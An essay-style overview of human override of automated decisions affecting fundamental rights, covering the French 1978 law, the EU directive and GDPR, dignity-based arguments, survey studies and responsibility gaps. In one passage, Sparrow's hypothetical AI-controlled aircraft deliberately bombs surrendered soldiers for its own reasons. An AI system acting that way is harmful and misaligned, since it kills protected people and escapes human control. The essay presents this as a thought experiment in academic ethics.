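# Human override of automated decisions that affect fundamental rights

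## What it means to override an automated decision

Human override means that a person sets aside, changes or stops the output of a computer system so that human judgement takes effect. It matters most when the output is a decision about someone, such as whether she stays in custody, gets a mortgage, keeps her job or continues to receive a pension. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) lists custody, sentencing, parole, education, housing, social welfare, credit and insurance as fields where people increasingly delegate such decisions, directly or indirectly, to algorithms. Many lawyers, philosophers and governments hold that a person should make the final decision in at least some of these fields. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) is typical in arguing that humans should retain the final say, or at least a power of review, "especially where decisions affect life opportunities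 or liberty".

### The benefit case

An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A woman with two children lives on a state benefit for people with low incomes. Each month, the agency that pays her runs a computer system that compares what claimants have declared with tax records, payroll data and addresses, and scores each claimant's likelihood of fraud. In March her score jumps because an employer has filed another woman's wages under her insurance number. The system flags her as a likely fraudster and her payments stop. A letter informing her arrives a week later, when her rent is already due.

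An *automated decision* is a decision about a person in which a computer system produces the outcome. The system may apply a fixed rule, such as stopping payment when declared and recorded income differ by more than a set amount, or a learned model fitted to past cases of fraud. This difference matters less to the claimant than what happened between the score and the stopped payment.

Suppose an agency's payment software cancels a transfer to a woman because her score crossed a threshold. This is a *solely automated decision*, one that takes effect without meaningful human involvement. If the flag instead goes to a caseworker with her file attached, and the agency expects him to weigh both before deciding whether to stop the money, the score is *decision support*.

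Real and nominal review are easy to distinguish in principle but may not be in practice. A caseworker who receives three hundred flags a day and clicks "confirm" on each without examining it provides only *nominal review*. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to its government, addressed this problem in a 2014 study. According to a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the Conseil wanted it confirmed that human intervention must be real and not merely formal. *The right to human decision* adds that the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision is often unclear already and that decision-makers who combine the two will blur it further, a difficulty that good faith alone will not remove.

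Suppose, finally, that the caseworker does look, notices that the wages come from a town four hundred kilometres away, rings the employer, and lets the payment go through. He has overridden the system, and the claimant may never learn that anything was wrong. He acted as an *overseer*, a person inside the organisation who watches a system and may override it before or while its outputs take effect.

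If he had missed the error, she would have needed a way to make the agency look again. *Human review* is reconsideration of an automated decision by a person with the power to change it, usually at the request of the affected person. The woman can demand a review, whereas nobody outside the agency can insist that its staff use their power to override, which the agency grants and can take away. Review comes after the money has stopped, and it helps her only if she knows about it and asks. But the reviewer gets to hear from her, the one person who knows for certain that she never worked in that town. An agency could offer either safeguard without the other.

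### Contest, opt out, exclude

The phrase "right to a human decision" covers a family of claims, and *The right to human decision* separates three of them.

Under a right to contest, the machine decides first, but a human reviewer has final authority. The claimant whose payments have stopped could require an official to reopen her case. A right to opt out applies before the decision, so when she applied for the benefit, she could have asked for a person to assess her instead of the system. A right to exclude machines from a whole class of decisions applies whatever she chooses. Parliament would forbid the agency to let a computer decide whether to stop anyone's benefit for suspected fraud.

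These forms place different burdens on claimants and agencies. Contesting demands little of the agency, since most people will not complain, but it leaves the work to those the system has wronged, some of whom will be ill, frightened or unable to follow the decision letter. Opting out requires foresight from the claimant and obliges the agency to keep a human procedure running alongside the automated one. Exclusion protects people who would never have complained, but it also binds claimants who would prefer an automated decision, perhaps because they distrust the caseworker. Strictly speaking, only contesting involves an override, because under the other two there is no automated decision to set aside. The exception is a weaker kind of exclusion, in which the machine may advise but its advice may not be the sole basis of the decision. The value of that rule depends on whether the person deciding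 is free to depart from the advice and does so when they should.

Lists of principles often include several forms of the right to human involvement. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022) has separate entries for the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, the right to contest a decision and have a person review it, and the right to choose contact with a human being rather than a robot, which applies only where no competing legitimate ground outweighs it. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have backed some form of the right. However, Shany finds in *From digital rights to international human rights* that laws and treaties vary in which decisions they cover, how much human involvement they require, and whether they provide a ban, an opt-out or an appeal.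 Huq concluded in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no jurisdiction had precisely defined the right.

### Which rights are at stake

Fundamental rights are entitlements that constitutions and human rights treaties guarantee people against the state and, through the state, against one another. According to Shany, a human right in international law belongs to every human being, cannot be lost through status or conduct, and imposes duties on states, including a duty to protect people from companies. States may restrict most of these rights to protect other people's rights or an important public interest. An online shop whose software miscalculates a discount wrongs its customer but does not affect a fundamental right.

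Automated decisions can affect many fundamental rights. The right to liberty is at stake when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial because a risk score predicts that he will not return to court. Huq lists bail, welfare and employment among the matters in which state bodies increasingly rely on machine-learning tools. The right to a fair trial is at stake if a score lengthens a sentence and the defendant cannot find out how the score was calculated. In the United States, much of that protection falls under due process, which includes the right to understand the reasons for certain major decisions and the right to contest them openly. *Position* (2025) argues that AI in its current form cannot guarantee either right and should therefore not make decisions to which due process applies.

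A lending model raises a question of non-discrimination when it turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than others with the same income and repayment record. A recruitment program that rejects an application before any recruiter has opened it affects the right to work. The benefit case concerns both social security and privacy, since the agency could score the woman only by assembling a profile of her from records she gave to different offices for different purposes. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court raised this concern in 1983, when it struck down parts of a census law. Celeste and De Gregorio recount in *Digital Humanism* that the judges warned that automated processing could yield a "partial or essentially complete personality profile" whose accuracy and use the person could not adequately control.

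Whether the right to a human decision is itself a fundamental right is a separate question. Shany finds it hard to derive from established rights such as privacy, freedom of expression or due process, so recognising it would mean creating a new human right. He thinks this is already happening, as the claim moves from data protection statutes into charters with a constitutional tone. He grants that the wider thesis that digital rights are becoming human rights is controversial. He also grants that lawmakers who promote the right to a human decision tend not to claim broad political support for it across nations.

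### From the French law of 1978 to the declaration of 2022

The idea of human override is older than most of the technology it now applies to. In early 1974, French newspapers and the public reacted sharply to SAFARI, a government project to give each person a single identifier across all public registers. The prime minister forbade new links between files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards.

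The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few actual violations of liberty. It was more concerned about what would come later, starting with the effects of the computer's reputation for never being wrong. It wrote that a computer can catch contradictions in its data but cannot be astonished, and that a deduction can be logically correct and still be tendentious or unjust. It expected people to treat the computer's results as authoritative anyway, and whoever relied on them would usually have an interest in invoking that authority. The commission accepted payroll software, which applies precise rules to objective facts. It also accepted officials using computers to prepare a decision, provided that they really exercised their own judgement before deciding. But it said that leaving the appraisal of human situations entirely to the machine would be a *démission*, an abdication.

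Article 2 of the government's 1976 bill barred judicial and administrative decisions that involved appraising human behaviour from resting solely on automated processing. Parliament reworked the rule, and the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became law on 6 January 1978. The new rule covered decisions by private bodies as well as public ones and was stricter for courts, but it applied only where the processing defined the person's profile or personality. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and to contest the information and reasoning behind automated results held against them. Article 1 required more generally that computing serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. The law therefore included two of the three forms of the right from the beginning, a limited exclusion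 in Article 2 and a right to contest in Article 3.

Celeste and De Gregorio found no rule comparable to France's in any other European data protection statute before the EU's directive, or in the international instruments of 1980 and 1981 on which the directive's drafters otherwise drew. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, contrasts the European tradition of putting a person into the process to protect individual dignity with an American tradition of promoting full automation to establish the fairness and objectivity of computers.

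The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a rule like the French one in 1990. It was concerned that powerful institutions were compiling extensive profiles of people, and that a person judged on their "data shadow" alone lost any capacity to influence the outcome. The Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) added a second reason, close to the one the French commissioners had given, which was that the output of sophisticated software looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Both worries lie behind Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), which gave every person a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates such things as performance at work, creditworthiness,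 reliability or conduct. The French rule was a prohibition addressed to decision-makers, whereas the directive gave the individual a right, which Shany reads as a right to opt out.

The EU kept the rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Celeste and De Gregorio think the new article essentially restates the old one, while *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* finds stronger protection in it, at least on its face. In the preamble, the legislators stated the general aim that data processing should serve mankind, and they also mentioned newer concerns about errors in the data and discriminatory effects on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

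The European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles of 2022, a political text by the EU's institutions, expresses concern for people's safety and their fundamental rights as a whole. Shany reports that it contains a commitment to human supervision of the algorithmic systems that affect them. Supervision is the overseer's job, so the declaration describes what organisations should arrange on a claimant's behalf rather than what she may demand.

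### Two questions

The French commissioners of 1975 thought that some nuances of feeling and morality would always escape computers, however refined the machines became. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, starts instead from significant evidence that automation works well in health care, transport, public administration and other high-stakes fields. She observes that lawmakers nevertheless want a human in the loop, and want one more as the stakes rise. In the benefit case, her puzzle is whether the agency still owes the claimant a human judgement if the fraud system wrongly stops far fewer payments than the caseworkers did before the agency bought it.

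If it does, the question remains whether a power to override will give her one. The same commissioners, writing about the large computer models then coming into use for planning, described an official who is responsible for a decision but cannot examine the model's workings, and who has only his common sense to set against a system that looks impressively scientific. The caseworker with three hundred flags on his screen is in much the same position. He may set any of them aside, but it is uncertain whether he will know when to and whether he will do it.

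## Why being judged by a machine alone may offend dignity

If the agency in the benefit case owes the claimant a human judgement even when its fraud system makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers, the reason cannot be accuracy. Most defenders of that view appeal instead to human dignity, the equal worth of every person, which forbids treating anyone merely as an object or a means. Their argument has a common form:

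1. Whoever takes a grave decision about a person owes her the treatment that her dignity requires.
2. Her dignity requires X.
3. A computer system deciding alone cannot provide X.
4. So a solely automated decision in a grave matter wrongs her, even if it is correct.

Lawyers and philosophers give four main accounts of what dignity requires when a decision is made about a person. In German constitutional law, it requires that the person take part in the process and not be merely its object. Some philosophers say it requires a decision-maker who recognises them as a person. Others say it requires a judgement about that individual rather than about people who resemble them, or a hearing and reasons. Writers often treat these requirements as the same, although a machine might satisfy one and fail another.

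In a thought experiment, Adam and Ben have each burgled a house and pleaded guilty, with the same criminal record and the same mitigating circumstances. A judge sentences Adam to three years. A computer system sentences Ben to three years, with no judge involved. Three years is the correct sentence for both men, and the system is right as often as the judge. If Ben has a complaint that Adam lacks, it cannot be about bias, the risk of error or the length of the sentence.

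### Objects and subjects

In 1785 Kant wrote that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever has dignity cannot. *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics* (Hanna and Kazim, 2021) starts from this passage. *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) cites Kant's formula of humanity, under which we must treat others "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because people routinely use one another as means, as a passenger uses a bus driver. Orwat follows two interpreters of Kant, Peter Schaber and Christine Korsgaard, for whom the test is whether the other person could consent. A swindler treats his victim merely as a means because nobody can consent to a deception while being deceived by it.

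Günter Dürig, a German constitutional lawyer, turned the idea into a legal test in the 1950s. Under his *object formula*, the state violates dignity when it degrades a human being to an object, a mere means or an interchangeable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court applied the formula in 1969 in a case about a compulsory sample survey of the population. According to Orwat, it held that the state may not register and catalogue a person's entire personality as if taking an inventory of things. The court also developed a "subject formula", which prohibits treatment that fundamentally calls into question a person's standing as a subject with value in their own right.

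Ben may not have a complaint under either formula. Prison coerces him no more than it coerces Adam. He could also reasonably consent to a system as accurate as the judge, especially if it spared him six months on remand. German lawyers disagree about cases like his. Orwat reports that Dammann and Simitis argued in 1997 that assessing someone's personality by computer alone, from stored data, ignores his individuality and degrades him to a mere object of computer operations. Martini and Nink held in 2017 that a person ceases to be a subject only when an automated procedure harms him without giving him an appropriate way to defend himself. On their view, Ben has no complaint if he had a lawyer and could appeal. He has one if the system sentenced him without letting him speak, but so would a man whom a human judge treated that way.

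Dammann and Simitis's reading of Article 15 of the 1995 directive shows how the object formula moved from constitutional law into data protection. The German court had laid the groundwork in its 1983 census judgment, where it derived from dignity and the free development of personality a right to "informational self-determination", the authority to decide on the disclosure and use of one's own data. Commentators then used the same terms to justify Article 15's rule on automated decisions and, later, Article 22 of the GDPR.

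Jones attributes the contrast between this European concern with dignity and American confidence in automation to culture and history. De Groot (2019), in *AI-infused decisions*, connects European pessimism about automation with the Second World War, when administrative innovations supported the machinery of destruction. This history alone does not establish whether Europeans learned what happens to people once officials handle them as entries in a register, or acquired a sensitivity that others have no reason to share.

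### Someone to bear the weight

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two kinds of respect. One is esteem for merit, such as a good pianist earns. The other, *recognition respect*, means giving a fact about someone its proper weight when deciding what to do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the example of a dentist, whom people respect in this sense when their decisions take into account that she is a dentist. Respecting someone as a person means giving due weight to the fact that she is a person. A court may think very little of Ben's character and still owe him full recognition respect.

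Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that when a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a treatment that would save him, he deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in his particular life. She must "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the judgement for this man, knowing what it will do to him, and telling him so. In Susienka's view, computer systems cannot do this because they lack self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that human beings share. Nor does an official who only reads out a system's result bear that weight.

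Susienka draws on the debate about whether autonomous weapons should be allowed to kill, but her own cases leave time for thought and involve people who already have obligations to each other, such as a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient. She adds that people who hand such decisions to machines also diminish their own dignity.

On this account Ben has lost something that Adam received. Susienka says the threat to dignity would remain even if human experts agreed that the machine had decided correctly. Her article describes a risk of degrading dignity, whereas the abstract on the journal's page for *Bearing the Moral Weight* calls a machine decision in some such cases an injustice in itself. She also considers the objection that a court which sentenced everyone by computer would treat all defendants as equals. She answers that the court would treat them all the same, but no judge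 would recognise any of them as a human being of equal worth. Even if a future system could bear moral weight, she would still question handing decisions to something outside the relationships that bind people together.

It is harder to say what Adam gained. He cannot see into the judge's mind, and she may not have been paying attention to him. If recognition happens in the decision-maker's mind, he may have received none and never find out. Susienka could reply that people can wrong us without our noticing, as when a friend mocks us behind our back. That seems right, but it means that a human judge does not guarantee the recognition Ben lacks.

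Critics object that a caseworker with three hundred flags on his screen shows the claimant no more recognition than the software does, and they ask why a human should then be required. One reply is that the caseworker is failing in a duty he could fulfil. The claimant can reproach him and the agency can give him fewer files, whereas it makes no sense to reproach software. This explains why the caseworker is at fault, but the claimant still gets no recognition from anyone. The Prindle Institute (2026), an American university ethics centre, reaches a similar conclusion about justification. It calls an official's presence "merely performative" if his only reason for a decision is the algorithm's output, and says that one might as well remove him.

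Susienka is doubtful about override for related reasons. She thinks people who can override a system's output would seldom do so, because of psychological and institutional pressure to conform. Even someone who did endorse the output would be more distant from the person affected. Her argument therefore supports a stronger requirement than override, namely that a person form the judgement and have enough time to consider whose life it concerns.

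### Judgement about one person

Many people who object to automated decisions complain that a system sorts them without considering them as individuals. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* quotes a typical version of this complaint, that before a judge, an employer or a mortgage lender we want to be seen as we are, "rather than as mere bundles of shared traits". Patients have a similar worry, which researchers call "uniqueness neglect".

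The complaint applies best to *statistical discrimination*, the use of cheap information about a group in place of a costly examination of the individual. Orwat's example is using a pilot's age as a stand-in for the ability to fly. Machine learning extends the practice to categories nobody has named, often built from data about groups the person being judged never belonged to.

Susienka makes the stronger, partly true claim that machine judgements rest on data about other people and that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case".

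A system that predicts reoffending is *calibrated* if, among people with a score of s, a share s go on to reoffend. If such a system gives Ben a score of 0.7, about 700 of every thousand people with his score will reoffend and 300 will not, and the score does not show whether Ben will. Other figures also fit him. Perhaps 40 per cent of men his age reoffend, 55 per cent of burglars from his district, and 20 per cent of those who have held a job for two years. He belongs to all three groups, and the data do not show which rate is his. A model that combines the three puts him in a smaller group, but he is still being judged as a member of a group.

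A probability based on a group can still be useful in deciding about one person. A surgeon tells a patient that 95 in 100 people in her condition survive one operation and 60 in 100 survive another. The patient cannot know whether she would survive either, but she would be foolish to ignore the figures. The same holds for a benefit agency. If 90 per cent of the claimants it flags are fraudsters, stopping a thousand payments wrongs 100 honest people, and if only 10 per cent are, it wrongs 900. The percentage therefore determines how likely the agency is to wrong each individual whose payment it stops.

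Susienka's claim is strongest where a decision blames someone for something in the past. Suppose that 80 per cent of the claimants in a block of flats under-declare their income. Few people would think it fair to find a claimant guilty of fraud because she lives there, though 80 per cent is well above the "more likely than not" standard of many civil courts. People would more readily believe a neighbour who says he saw her at work, even if such neighbours are right only 80 per cent of the time. A common explanation is that the neighbour's evidence depends on what she did. If she had been honest, he would probably have had nothing to report, but the figure for the block would have stayed the same. Probability alone may therefore be a poor ground for blame, but it is still informative. When a court or a parole board asks what someone will do next, it has to rely largely on probability, whether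 a person or a machine makes the prediction.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer took the objection further in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that human judgement also generalises, even when we call it individual. When the judge decides Adam's remorse is sincere, she relies on what she learned from other defendants who wept in the dock. A bank manager who trusts a firm handshake is also relying on a generalisation, and it is probably a worse one than the bank's software would use.

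Schauer's point refutes the idea that dignity rules out generalisation as such, but it does not refute a narrower requirement that Orwat takes from the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson. On Eidelson's account, to treat someone as an individual, a decision-maker must give appropriate weight to reasonably available and relevant evidence of how that person has used his freedom to shape his life. She must also judge his choices without disparaging his capacity to make them for himself. These conditions allow her to use statistics, but not to ignore what a person has done because his postcode is easier to look up.

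By this standard, whether Ben has been wronged depends on how the system arrived at three years. If it weighed what he stole, his earlier convictions and his attempt to repay the owner, he has no complaint. If it added a year because his brothers are in prison and took one off because he is left-handed, he has been wronged, even though the sentence happens to be correct. Adam would have the same complaint about a judge who reasoned that way. In practice, the two cases still differ because Ben might never learn about the extra year. Orwat notes that the public can examine and dispute an openly stated criterion, such as an age limit, but usually cannot do so with categories that a machine has constructed.

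### A hearing and reasons

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from an older meaning of dignity as rank, which let a nobleman insist on treatment that a peasant could not. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), he suggests that modern law has raised everyone to a high rank instead of abolishing rank. Much of that rank consists of procedural rights, such as notice of the charge, a hearing, a chance to answer the evidence and a reasoned decision. Unlike a dangerous dog or a derelict building, a person has a view about what should be done with them, and the law must take it into account.

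This account fits the benefit case well. The agency stopped the woman's money before she knew anyone suspected her, although she could have cleared up the confusion in a sentence. But she was owed a hearing even if it would have changed nothing. Orwat finds the same idea in the work of the American scholars Danielle Citron and Margot Kaminski, who value discretion and rights of appeal and correction because they give people recognition as well as prevent errors.

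Giving reasons serves a similar purpose. Tal Zarsky, another of Orwat's sources, argues that telling someone which correlation was applied to them is not enough, since the result can still look arbitrary to them. The woman could have answered a letter saying that a named employer had reported wages under her number, but not one saying that claimants who move twice in a year are often fraudsters, because that contains no accusation against her.

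Ben's case then depends on the procedure, not on who or what decided. The system might accept a statement from him, change the sentence when he raises something relevant, and give reasons that he can challenge before a higher court. If Adam's judge reads Adam's sentence from a list before his lawyer has stood up, Adam is the one who has suffered the indignity.

The objection that nobody heard Ben, because a hearing needs a listener who understands what he says, relies on Susienka's requirement of recognition. Without that requirement, the demand for a hearing counts against automated systems that don't allow one. The object formula, at least as Martini and Nink read it, counts against the same systems, and Eidelson's test counts against systems that ignore what a person has done. Only the requirement of recognition gives Ben a complaint however well the system has treated him.

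### Vague words and wrong answers

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics because it either restates familiar principles, above all respect for persons and their autonomy, or serves as a slogan. If she is right, calling automated sentencing an offence against dignity does not help explain whatever is wrong with it.

Orwat replies that courts have made the concept more precise by applying it, above all in Germany. They have done so for surveillance and censuses, but two pairs of German commentators, working from the same formula, still disagree about Ben. Hanna and Kazim try to refute the sceptic more directly by asking whether she could rationally consent to being beheaded merely for her ethnicity or beliefs. She will say no, and they argue that any adequate reason she gives must presuppose her own dignity. Macklin could answer that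 the sceptic objects because she has a life and wants to go on living it, which respect for persons already covers. Even if Hanna and Kazim do show that dignity exists, an agency could not use their argument to decide how to design its software.

A better reply is to state the demands without the word "dignity": that a person be allowed to answer the evidence, that he be judged on what he did, and that someone who understands what the decision will do to him make it. Each demand is clear enough to argue about. Macklin's criticism applies to people who use the word to end a discussion before saying which of these they mean.

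A more serious objection is that wrong decisions also offend dignity. A judge who wrongly sends a man to prison fails to respect him, even if they meet face to face, and a caseworker who treats an honest mother as a cheat insults her. If machines made fewer such mistakes, insisting on human judgement would protect one aspect of dignity while harming another. Huq goes further, rejecting the usual grounds for a right to a human decision and suggesting a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

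The man wrongly in prison has dignity too, so there are claims of dignity on both sides of any such trade, even though Kant's view that dignity is above all price may seem to forbid it. Hanna and Kazim call the worth of each person infinite, yet they hold that saving two people is twice as good as saving one. By similar reasoning, it matters how many people each procedure would wrongly imprison.

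Susienka concedes much of this. She allows that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, for instance when the alternative is a long delay. She also accepts that people who have repeatedly suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine, and she would not stop them from having an AI judge. She asks societies to acknowledge the loss and decide through public deliberation where to accept it. On this view, dignity remains a reason for human judgement even when a machine is more accurate, though the gain in accuracy may outweigh it.

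### What people mind

Feeling slighted by a machine's decision is different from being wronged by it, but whether people feel slighted bears on how seriously to take the argument. Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, surveyed Americans who had been through a job interview in the previous year. An AI had evaluated 98 of them, and a person on a video call had evaluated the other 99. On a scale from 1 to 5, those evaluated by the AI rated the respect they received at 3.91 on average, against 4.61 for the others. The AI group also thought the process was more biased. The difference in respect remained after the researchers controlled for perceived bias, but the difference in perceived bias disappeared after they controlled for respect.

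The two groups might have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a second study with 195 people whose interviews had included both kinds of evaluator. Each person was randomly assigned to recall one or the other, and those who recalled the AI again felt less respected (3.80 against 4.30). A later study in the series attributed the effect to participants' sense that the AI had not considered their particular characteristics. That finding fits the complaint about individual judgement more closely than the demand for someone to bear the weight of the decision.

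*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested whether people want a human involved only to catch mistakes. In the study, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in six features: who decided, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent), and whether it offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after rejection and an independent audit for bias. This random variation made it possible to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that respondents would choose a system.

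| Change in the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human then decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
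| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Applicants valued human re-review almost equally at rates of wrongful rejection between 10 and 30 per cent, within a margin that the researchers had fixed in advance. This suggests that they did not want re-review only to correct errors, since they would then have valued it more as errors became more common. The value they placed on having a human decide did not rise either. It was slightly lower at the highest error rate, though that drop depended on the statistical model.

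Wang and colleagues are careful about what this implies. The choices were hypothetical, and none of the systems was free of error. Respondents may have doubted that re-review would work in a company that made so many mistakes. A wish for standing, a concern for dignity and a distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern. The results count against the view that people value procedure only as a way to correct errors, but they do not establish that dignity is what people value.

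Studies of courts have mixed results. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports an experiment in which participants found a human judge procedurally fairer than a robot judge in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. It also reports a Dutch survey in which 958 respondents rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts in important judicial matters. In *For Me or Against Me?*, people reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision when it came from an AI, because they thought the AI fairer. A machine's rejection may also be easier to accept because no person intended it.

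These mixed feelings support one last objection, that the insult is a matter of manners. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), one participant called it "very impolite and disrespectful" for an AI to question a human, and thought humans should question humans and AIs should question AIs. Manners change, as they did with answering machines, which many callers once resented. Attitudes to automated decisions can change within a single survey. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports a survey of more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany and other countries. Those who first thought about AI decisions worried more about discrimination by human recruiters, and those who first thought about human discrimination worried less about AI.

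Even so, an insult that rests on convention is a real insult while the convention lasts. A judge who passed sentence with his feet on the desk would show contempt, although only convention gives the gesture that meaning. An agency therefore has a reason to have a person decide for as long as it knows that claimants will take a machine's verdict as an insult. This convention also seems less European than the legal history suggests, since the respondents in both Chun and Wang were Americans.

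If people stopped feeling insulted by a machine's judgment, the arguments for a hearing and for judging people on their own conduct would still hold, because neither depends on that feeling. Susienka's argument would also hold, since it is based on what machines cannot do, but she would have to persuade people who were content with a machine's verdict that it had wronged them.

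## Who answers for a decision no person made

Suppose the woman in the benefit case does not mind that the decision was automated. She has still missed her rent, and she wants to know who is responsible. She could blame a caseworker who had carelessly stopped her money, but when software stops it, everyone at the agency can truthfully say they did not make the decision. Many defenders of human override treat this as reason enough to keep a person in charge. They assume that nobody is responsible for a solely automated decision and that adding a person would fix this. Several philosophers dispute the first assumption, and accidents in aviation and nuclear power cast doubt on the second.

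### Control and knowledge

Before blaming someone for a harm, philosophers usually ask whether she had enough control over what happened and whether she knew, or should have known, what she was doing. Kiener (2025) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. A passenger who sees that the driver is about to hit a cyclist does not meet the control condition, because she isn't driving. If a nurse injects the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, she controls the injection but does not meet the epistemic condition. Ignorance does not always excuse people. A driver who hits a cyclist because he shut his eyes is still to blame, since he should have been looking.

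*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies these conditions to machines. Responsibility for an ordinary machine lies with whoever controls it. An operator who follows the manual knows what the machine will do and is responsible for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible.

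Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines a rover on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his algorithm was sound and that the rover chose its route from pictures it took after landing, which he never saw.

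The programmer of a conventional system writes every instruction and can find the faulty line. In a neural network, what the system has learned is spread across many numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules. Its makers can run test cases and watch the results, but they cannot look up what it will do in a case they have not tried. They also lose control if the system keeps learning in use, because its behaviour then depends increasingly on what it encounters. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve. In Matthias's example, a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. This can happen even if there is a mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually fall to the minimum.

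Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over some actions of learning machines to bear responsibility for them. He called this a *responsibility gap*, where a system causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his claim as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Matthias did not think societies could realistically give up learning machines, so he wanted a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

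A fraud model fits only part of Matthias's description. If the vendor trained it on ten years of cases and then froze it, it no longer learns, so the agency can measure its error rate before relying on it. The managers then know that they will stop payments to some honest people, but not which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote about lifts because a percentage cannot rule out a particular error. That is true, but a manager who knowingly accepts a risk on other people's behalf has made a choice, and those people can ask her to justify it.

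Matthias also anticipated the proposal to have a person check the machine. He discusses a system that identifies lung cancer in microscope images, intended for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would be pointless, because a clinic that had one would not need the machine. The point applies less strongly to benefit agencies, which do employ caseworkers. But if caseworkers examined every file thoroughly, the agency would lose much of the saving it bought the software to achieve.

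### The weapon that chose its target

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who would be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and a human pilot who did the same for those reasons would face trial.

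Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose its target. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that the victims' relatives could recognise as punishment.

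Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would risk punishing her for something she could not control. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who that person is and what reasons he or she had. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

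Sparrow's responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias's. Sparrow says that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that nobody could reliably predict what it would do, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, and the commander would remain responsible for shells that landed off target. The gap opens only when the machine really makes the choice. By that standard, a fraud model that turns wage records into a score is closer to artillery than to a child soldier, and the people who decided to stop payments above a certain score remain responsible for the results.

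Sparrow also doubts that giving a human the last word solves the problem. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and marks each object on the display as friend or foe. If the computer marks a friendly aircraft as hostile, the pilot decides to fire, but he relies on a judgement he did not make and has no time to check. A caseworker who sees a fraud score but not the wage records behind it depends on the system in the same way.

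### Whether there is a gap

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts those who have replied into people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who think they should worry us. The doubters disagree about what Matthias and Sparrow got wrong.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim that commanders lack control. He argues that a commander controls an outcome if it would follow her order in all relevantly similar situations and would not occur without the order, even if she does not choose the steps in between. She must also have been able to choose not to launch the weapon. The test does not settle whether she knew enough to be responsible. By this test, the director of the benefit agency controlled whether honest claimants would lose money to the fraud system, because some would lose money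 as long as she ran it and none would if she switched it off. It is less clear that she controlled whether this particular woman would be one of them.

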